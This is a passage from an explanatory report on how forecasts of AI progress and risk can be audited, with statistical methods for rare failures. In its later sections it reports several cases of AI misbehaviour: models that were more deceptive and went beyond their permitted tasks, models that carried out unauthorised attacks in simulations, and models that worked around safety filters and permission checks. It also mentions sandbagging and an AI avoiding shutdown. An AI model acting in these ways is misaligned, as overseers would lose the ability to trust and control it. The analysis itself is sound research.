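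A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a superforecaster gave fast AI progress a 10% chance. She gave the four outcomes chances of 70%, 60%, 90% and 20% if progress was fast, and much lower chances if it was slow. These beliefs fit the group's published percentages. The chance of all four outcomes is then about 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2, which is 0.8%, or 1 in 130. That would be a bad miss, but even a sensible forecaster will sometimes miss that badly.

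The comparison between the groups also depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts' joint probability for them was about 1 in 500, 65 times the superforecasters'. If a single surprise drove all four, the experts' figure is 8.6%, less than four times the superforecasters'. Tournament organisers could narrow this range by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a gold medal if the MATH score is high.

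### Later forecasts of test scores

Superforecasters were also too cautious outside the tournament. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores by several groups. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind did so by the widest margin. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. These results overlap with the tournament's, since both include the MATH benchmark and much of the same period.

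The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered that round of questions. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks.

One of LEAP's forecasts for 2026 has already proved too low. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. The institute says the final result for 2026 can't be below 33%, even if later sets of problems are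 harder.

However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' median forecast was equivalent to about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a lucky result was more likely because the question was about the best score among several models. The experts' forecast was probably too low, but the difference was only about three problems.

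LEAP's other forecasts for 2026, such as those for the capacity of the largest data centres and the value of AI companies per employee, cover the period to the end of the year. As with time horizons, people who check forecasts of record scores early will tend to find underestimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round of questions that included METR's time horizon. The time-horizon forecasts may be hard to settle with METR's current tasks.

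#### The AI Digest survey

A different group of forecasters came much closer. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three quarters of the participants reported some experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

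| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

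The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which the organisers added a few weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, a much better result than in the 2022 tournament. But "no change" is a weak baseline when scores are rising this fast, and a forecast that extended the trend would have been harder to beat.

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3's release and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. On Cybench, participants erred for different reasons. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that some had not extrapolated the trend, while others thought companies would hesitate to publish a high hacking score. Forecasts of published scores therefore depend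 partly on what forecasters expect companies to publish.

On SWE-bench Verified, participants overestimated progress, forecasting a score of 88%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the scores down. In February 2026, however, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 and solved the rest of the benchmark's 500 problems would score about 84%, so the 88% forecast may have been wrong more because of faulty tests than because of the models' abilities.

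Participants could also give ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the outcome. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, 702 of 906 valid ranges (77%) contained it, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only seven outcomes. Fewer than half of the participants gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful forecasters.

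Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found signs of overconfidence in readers' forecasts before any outcome was known. He asked them for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Their ranges for how well AI would do in programming contests were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini saw the same pattern throughout the survey, which suggests that the group did not just misjudge one subject.

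### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The AI Digest also tested how well people could foresee dangers from AI, using OpenAI's own risk ratings as a proxy. It asked whether OpenAI would raise these ratings during 2025. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

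The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. All three ratings rose, but this doesn't show that participants generally underestimate danger. Even if their probabilities were right, all three would have risen 12% of the time if the outcomes were independent, and that chance could be as high as 30% if the outcomes were linked.

A higher rating also does not prove that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI concluded that participants had underestimated how much models could help a novice make a biological weapon. The AI Futures Project similarly judged that the bioweapons passage of *AI 2027* was on track, because OpenAI had raised its rating to High and Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 safeguards. One of the project's readers objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for those safeguards, and that OpenAI had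 described what it expected from future models. On that view, the ratings show that the companies took precautions but not how much the models could help a novice.

The outcome for revenue is more certain. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at a rate of $30.4 billion a year, almost twice the median forecast of $16 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the companies' combined figure was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

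The same participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. These participants, who follow AI closely, underestimated its sales and overestimated the public's interest in it.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Two studies of biological risk show how far forecasts of a test score can differ from forecasts of practical help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would reach certain abilities. One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

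Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey. AI had probably also gained a second ability, answering long questions about making biological threats. Participants considered 13 scenarios in all, and it is too soon to tell whether their forecasts for those that have not yet happened were too early.

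In the other study, forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research.

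In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the result with forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had made before learning it.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
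| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected the language models to more than double the success rate, but the group with the models did slightly worse. About four people succeeded with the models and five without them, so a modest benefit is still possible. But chance in the trial doesn't explain the overestimate, because four successes in about 77 people would be very unlikely if the true success rate with the models were 16%, let alone 27%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 13%.

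The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the groups were small and forecast only one trial. Virologists may underestimate how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner, which would also explain their high forecast for novices with only the internet.

Forecasters had overestimated the first trial's result and sharply lowered their expectations after hearing it. Their median forecast for people with language models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These forecasts could be too low if newer models help novices much more than the 2025 models did.

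### Programmers' productivity and the grading of *AI 2027*

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools produced a similar surprise. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut completion time by 24%. Economists forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

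After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. An auditor who settled the forecasts by asking the developers would have found the predictions nearly perfect. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, and it didn't measure how AI affects beginners or people using later models. In February 2026, METR reported that it could not measure the current effect reliably in a follow-up study, partly because developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier. A forecast of a speed-up may therefore be right for newer tools, but the original forecasts were about the early-2025 tools.

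The trial also undermined one of *AI 2027*'s estimates of uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the software side of AI research. The scenario predates METR's report of the slowdown, and its forecasters have since concluded that uplift at the start of 2025 was lower than they had assumed.

This led to a dispute about the AI Futures Project's headline grade of about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this average hid the most important result. On the project's own figures, uplift was only 17%, while measures less directly tied to practical ability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, raised the average considerably.

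Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the 17% reflected a wrong starting point more than slow growth. As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster believes that AI now makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.5 times by December, but the real figures are 1.1 and 1.3. The speedup grew by the predicted amount, but measured from her original 1.3, there was no growth. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for late 2025 was indeed close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

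The reply is convincing about the growth rate, but *AI 2027* still set the level of uplift too high, and readers relied on both. An audit should report errors in level and growth rate separately. It should also treat any figure for uplift with caution, since the authors concede that they cannot observe it directly. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median reported coding speed-up was two times, but METR's study of developers showed how wrong such self-reports can be.

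The authors also pointed out that revenue, a practical measure, had exceeded their scenario's prediction. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted pace when they graded it, though Lifland described it as about on trend a few months later. Valuations jump when a company raises money, so this part of the grade depends heavily on the month of grading. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later put the overall pace at about 70–90% of the scenario's.

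### Whether forecasters underestimate AI

| Kind of outcome | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The tournament's four AI results, Steinhardt's contests, LEAP's programming question, the virology test, Cybench and OSWorld | RE-Bench and FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified, in both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* |
| Adoption | Revenue in the AI Digest survey | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027* (slightly too low) | OpenAI's valuation in *AI 2027*, when first graded |
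| Productivity and practical help | None | None | METR's trial, Active Site's trial and the level of uplift in *AI 2027* |
| Harms | None clearly resolved | None clearly resolved | The effect of AI propaganda, in a 2021 scenario |

In this table, most forecasts of benchmark scores and the AI Digest's forecast of revenue underestimated AI, but for productivity and practical help, all three errors were overestimates. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI is therefore too broad.

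Even for benchmarks, the pattern depends on who made the forecast. The AI Digest's participants expected rapid progress and were roughly right about 2025, while forecasts by LEAP's experts, surveyed at the end of that year, were still too low. People who expect rapid progress will look well calibrated when progress is fast and may do badly if it slows. Within the AI Digest survey, though, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later (p = 0.39).

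Forecasters may have overestimated practical help in all three cases because they took benchmark scores as a guide to usefulness. Benchmarks give a model well-defined problems, and developers can train models to do well on them. In the two trials, people had to work out when to use a model, judge its advice and carry it out, and a high score is weak evidence of how well those steps will go. But both trials used models from 2025, and the uplift estimate in *AI 2027* shares a source with METR's result. Three partly related errors are too few to conclude that forecasters will keep overestimating practical help.

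### Forecasts of actual harm

Some of the tournament's resolved questions were about bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but they covered only a few unlikely events, none of which occurred, so they are weak evidence about accuracy. More harm questions resolve in 2030, including one on nuclear weapons and one on public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

Forecasts of harm from AI itself have even fewer outcomes to be checked against. The AI Futures Project could not decide whether the "MechaHitler" episode contradicted its prediction about extreme incidents. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in his earlier scenario from 2021. That counts as an overestimate, but it is his own general judgement, made without an agreed measure of the propaganda's effectiveness.

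A good record on other subjects cannot fill this gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

Waiting for outcomes is not a practical way to check forecasts of the worst harms. In the study that included the virology test, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. If one of these figures were the true risk every year, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

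An auditor can check whether people change their forecasts in the way they said they would. o3 had already matched the top team when Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about the risk of a similar epidemic in 2028. Going by the earlier answers, the forecasters should then have put the risk at about 1.5%, but their median was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the result of the laboratory trial.

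The two surveys had different groups of respondents, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Its respondents may not have known about o3's score, or may have thought that companies' safeguards offset the danger. The experts in the earlier study had expected strong safeguards to remove most of the added risk. But people may also overestimate how much a test result will change their minds. The institute could check this by asking the experts from the earlier study the same question again.

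## Which outcomes do audits miss?

Auditors can score only the forecasts whose outcomes they know, and these are not a representative sample of all the forecasts people make. Developers hold back some models, so nobody learns how those models would have behaved if released. Questions about when something will happen stay open longest when progress is slow. Companies decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds. A good warning can prevent the harm it describes. Forecasts of catastrophes are even harder to audit, because a probability that is ten times too low could go uncontradicted for decades.

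### Models that developers hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

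OpenAI's decision not to release the model implies a forecast that it would also have misbehaved too often in real use. Nobody will find out whether that forecast was right unless the company releases the model after all. Deployment simulation has the same gap, because Williams and colleagues check a forecast against real use only if the developer releases the model, and the forecast can influence that decision.

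Releasing only the models with low forecasts can make an unbiased forecasting method look biased. Suppose every new model would have a real harassment rate of 50 per 100,000, and a developer's simulation is equally likely to forecast 30, 50 or 70. The forecasts are right on average. But if the developer releases a model only when the forecast is 50 or less, the released models have an average forecast of 40 and a real rate of 50. An auditor would conclude that the method underestimates harassment by a fifth. The effect is stronger if the developer keeps adjusting a model and rerunning the simulation until the forecast is 50 or less, because some models will pass by luck.

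The distortion is probably small so far, since developers rarely withhold a model for safety reasons. It also explains little of the underestimation for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI had released that model before the team made its April forecasts. But unreleased models may become more common. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

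Developers could register a forecast for every model that reaches final testing and record what became of the model. An auditor could then report how many outcomes are missing. If she knew the release limit, she could also calculate how far an unbiased method's forecasts would fall below the outcomes for released models (10 per 100,000 in the example) and treat only a larger gap as evidence of bias. When employees use a model that is never released to the public, the developer can check the model's forecast against their sessions, though employees' requests differ from the public's.

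### Questions that are still open

As with record scores, forecasts about when something will happen tend to look like underestimates of progress when audited early. This is true even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the events that happen soonest are the first to resolve. In the survey on biological risk, for example, the virology scenario came true within months, while other scenarios are still unresolved.

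Suppose a panel gives each of ten unrelated abilities a 50% chance of arriving within four years, and expects the monthly chance of arrival to stay constant for any ability that hasn't yet arrived. An auditor checks after two years. Three abilities have arrived, after 6, 12 and 18 months, and seven have not. This matches the panel's forecasts, which implied about three arrivals by then: 10 × (1 − 0.5^(2/4)) = 2.9. But if the auditor scores only the three abilities that have arrived, the panel will seem to have underestimated the speed of progress in every case, because all three arrived before its median date.

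Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for trials in which many patients are still alive at the end, makes use of the open questions too. An open question does contain information, since the ability has taken at least two years to arrive. If the chance of arrival is constant, the estimate is simple:

Arrival rate = number of arrivals ÷ total waiting time

The three abilities that arrived took 3 years in total, and the seven that have not arrived have been pending for a combined 14 years so far. Three arrivals in 17 years is a rate of about 0.18 a year, which gives a median wait of 3.9 years (ln 2 divided by the rate), almost exactly what the panel forecast. Leaving out the seven open questions would wrongly lower the estimated median to eight months. Even with them included, the estimate is very uncertain because only three abilities have arrived, and its 95% interval runs from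 about 1.3 to 19 years.

Real questions open at different times, and the chance of arrival is seldom constant. The Kaplan–Meier estimate allows for both. The auditor takes the arrivals in order and multiplies:

Share not yet arrived = Π (1 − arrivals ÷ questions still being followed)

Suppose an audit covers ten abilities, each with its own forecasting question. One ability arrives after 6 months. Four of the other questions are only a year old at the time of the audit, so they drop out of the calculation after 12 months. One of the remaining five abilities arrives after 18 months. The estimated share that has not arrived after 18 months is 9/10 × 4/5 = 72%. Counting eight open questions out of ten would give 80% and make progress look slower than it was.

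Both calculations assume that questions don't drop out for reasons related to their answers. This assumption fails if evaluators retire a test because models have become too good at it. The auditor should then keep the last measurement as a lower bound. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so she can still score the probability that a forecaster gave to a result above 16 hours.

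### Thresholds that developers declare for themselves

OpenAI itself decided whether its three warnings about capability thresholds had come true, and it declared at least one threshold reached as a precaution. Counting a precaution as a correct forecast lets a company make its warning come true by acting on it, but counting it as a failure gives the company a reason to delay safeguards until it has proof.

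An auditor can avoid both problems by recording one of three outcomes for each case: the evidence shows that the model met the threshold, the evidence shows that it did not, or the company acted without knowing whether it had. She can then score the record twice, counting the uncertain cases first as hits and then as misses. If the two scores lead to different verdicts, the record is too ambiguous to support either.

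A company may also revise an outcome that an auditor has already scored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, describes how Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. An auditor who finished before this discovery would have treated the milder rating as final.

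Outside reviewers can reduce reliance on the company's own judgement. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of its February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This conclusion concerns the report's argument, and the risk may still have been very low. To settle a forecast, a reviewer would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as crossing the threshold.

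### Warnings that prevent the harm

When OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level, it also tightened security. If nobody steals or misuses the model, an auditor couldn't tell from that alone whether the warning was exaggerated or the precautions worked.

Suppose a company issues ten warnings, each of a 20% chance of a serious incident if it does nothing. Each time, it adds safeguards that cut the chance to 2%. There is then an 82% chance that none of the ten incidents happens. An auditor who scored the original 20% forecasts would have expected two incidents and might accuse the company of exaggerating, even though every warning was right.

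Conversely, a reassuring forecast may lead a company to relax its safeguards, and so help to cause the incident that proves it wrong.

The best remedy is a pair of conditional forecasts, such as "20% if we change nothing, 2% with the planned safeguards". The auditor scores the forecast whose condition was met. She must check that it was met, because a safeguard can fail unnoticed, as Anthropic's classifier did.

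The other forecast has no real-world outcome, but evaluators can sometimes test it in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). Developers can also count the dangerous attempts that their safeguards block, which shows how much there was to prevent.

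### "Very low" and "low" risk

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk that misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, will lead to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had rated very low. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) raised the rating to "low rather than very low".

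It is hard to name an observation that would prove either rating wrong. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against both, but low-probability events sometimes happen. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with both. Even the September change does not prove that the July rating was mistaken, because the change concerned a different model and Anthropic had learned more by then. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

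The same words can also describe different levels of risk. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another card, which had said "low" where a later section said "very low". Readers could not have used real-world events to determine which term was the mistake.

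Auditors can make more progress by examining the claims behind a rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, sets out some of the claims behind the "low" rating, including that the misalignment seen so far is not catastrophic and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Clear evidence of a model secretly pursuing its own aims would contradict the second claim. However, the post points out that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, is hard to detect.

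Anthropic already collects data that could support a proper forecast. In its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies, and it found no long-term strategic deception. The company could forecast that the rate of such workarounds will stay below 0.01% for the next six months, and commit to a higher rating if it confirms a single case of long-term strategic deception. It could also attach a probability to each label, so that readers know whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 10,000.

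### How little an absence of events proves

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. Simple arithmetic supports this. If an event has a probability p in each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N. The highest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

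(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N

If an auditor finds no case of a behaviour in 700,000 conversations, the upper bound on its rate is about 4 per million. At a billion conversations a day, that would still allow more than 4,000 cases daily. If the grader catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles.

It takes even more trials to decide between two low probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a serious incident a 0.1% chance in each trial and another gives it 1%. Each trial without an incident favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or 1.009. To favour the first forecaster by a factor of ten, the auditor needs:

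N = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 255 trials

A single incident favours the second forecaster's 1% over the first's 0.1% by a factor of ten. If it came after 255 trials without an incident, the total evidence would be about even.

How long it takes to collect 255 trials depends on what counts as a trial. A developer collects 255 conversations almost instantly, but if each trial is the release of a new model and there are five releases a year, it takes 51 years.

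### Extrapolating from the worst requests

One way round this problem is to measure how close a model comes to a rare failure. If a user sends the same request many times, a model that nearly always refuses may occasionally comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more requests.

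The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ once ψ is high enough:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to find the score that only one request in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed.

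Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase in requests lowers −ln p by the same factor. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful replies.

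#### What the researchers validated

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and tried them on four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to make each forecast and checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

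| | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error for the worst request, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean error for how many requests exceed a set danger level, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten means the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some very large misses raised the average. Accuracy improved with the size of the test.

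The researchers point out that both methods are biased, since an unbiased method should be too low half the time. The extreme-value method usually overestimates, which is the safer error for this purpose. But when they used it to choose between two models for generating test attacks, the overestimate grew with the length of the extrapolation, so its size at a billion requests is unknown.

The "deployment" in these tests was another sample of artificial requests, drawn from the same source as the test sample and at most a thousand times larger. The method does not account for people changing their requests, as attackers do when a model refuses. Most of the results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a key word. The mean error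 for the worst request was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5.

#### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed to sample whole replies. Many samples are needed because trying each request only once can miss rare harmful replies. The open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when given each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

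Their method, importance sampling, draws replies from a version of the model that they have altered to be less safe, then corrects for the alteration:

Estimate = (1/k) Σ h × (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

Here k is the number of replies, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful replies. Out of 500 replies, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000. If the researchers had drawn 500 replies from the real model, they would probably have seen no harmful ones.

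These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Harmless-looking changes in wording can also greatly alter the risk. For one request, a simple paraphrase raised the model Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A forecast based on one wording of each request could therefore be far too low.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. But this is a much easier test than extrapolating to a hundred times as many requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor cannot use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

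*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe replies, and searches near them for prompts that produce worse ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first level of severity, a tenth of those pass the second and a tenth of those pass the third, the overall probability is 1 in 1,000. The method can work with as few as 200 replies, and the researchers tried it on closed models including GPT-5.4. However, they tested only wasteful behaviour, such as excessively long or repetitive replies, and used artificial prompts. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, so an auditor could not use them to settle a forecast of that frequency.

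### Indirect checks on forecasts of catastrophe

Auditors have no outcomes and few useful near misses for checking forecasts that AI will cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. But they can ask forecasters which nearer-term events would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) tried this in 2023 with 11 people worried about such a catastrophe and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

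The participants looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by about 2030 that would shift their forecasts the most. An auditor can check whether someone's answers are consistent:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

In one of the study's examples, a worried participant puts the risk at 25%. She gives the crux a 20% chance, and would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. In 2030, the auditor can also check whether she has changed her forecast as promised.

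One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had gained dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

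The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would not much change either group's views, so even a thorough audit of benchmark forecasts would do little to settle their disagreement.

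Another objection is that people may not change their minds in the way they predicted, as the surveys on the virology test suggest. One of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because trusted peers would change their minds in response to surprising new information, but participants could also be deferring to the group. The researchers also leave open how much accuracy by 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100, and the institute's 2022 tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts.

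Reciprocal scoring is another indirect check, and it rewards forecasters without waiting until 2100. An organiser divides them into two groups that cannot communicate and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast accurately. If each group expects the other to be careful and well informed, its members' best strategy is to estimate the true probability, since the other group will probably end up close to it. This discourages careless and eccentric answers, which reduces noise.

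Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so it does not reveal a bias that both groups share and may even reward people for repeating one. A virologist with good private reasons to put a risk at 3% would score best by answering 0.3% if she expected the other group to say 0.3%. Organisers can test the method on questions that resolve within a year or two, but good results there might not carry over to catastrophes, where both groups may be relying on the same untested arguments.

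## Should the next forecast be corrected for past bias?

Correcting a forecast for past bias helps only if the bias recurs. In OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed content, correcting the forecast for each behaviour by that behaviour's past error would have made the GPT-5.4 forecasts worse on average. Applying the same modest correction to every forecast would have made them slightly better.

### Adding, multiplying and recalibrating

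The commuter whose 30-minute estimate was 7 minutes too low on average could add 7 minutes to next week's estimate or multiply it by 37/30. Both give 37 minutes for her usual drive, but for a trip she estimates at 60 minutes, adding gives 67 and multiplying gives 74. Adding makes sense if she loses the time looking for parking, and multiplying makes sense if traffic slows the whole journey.

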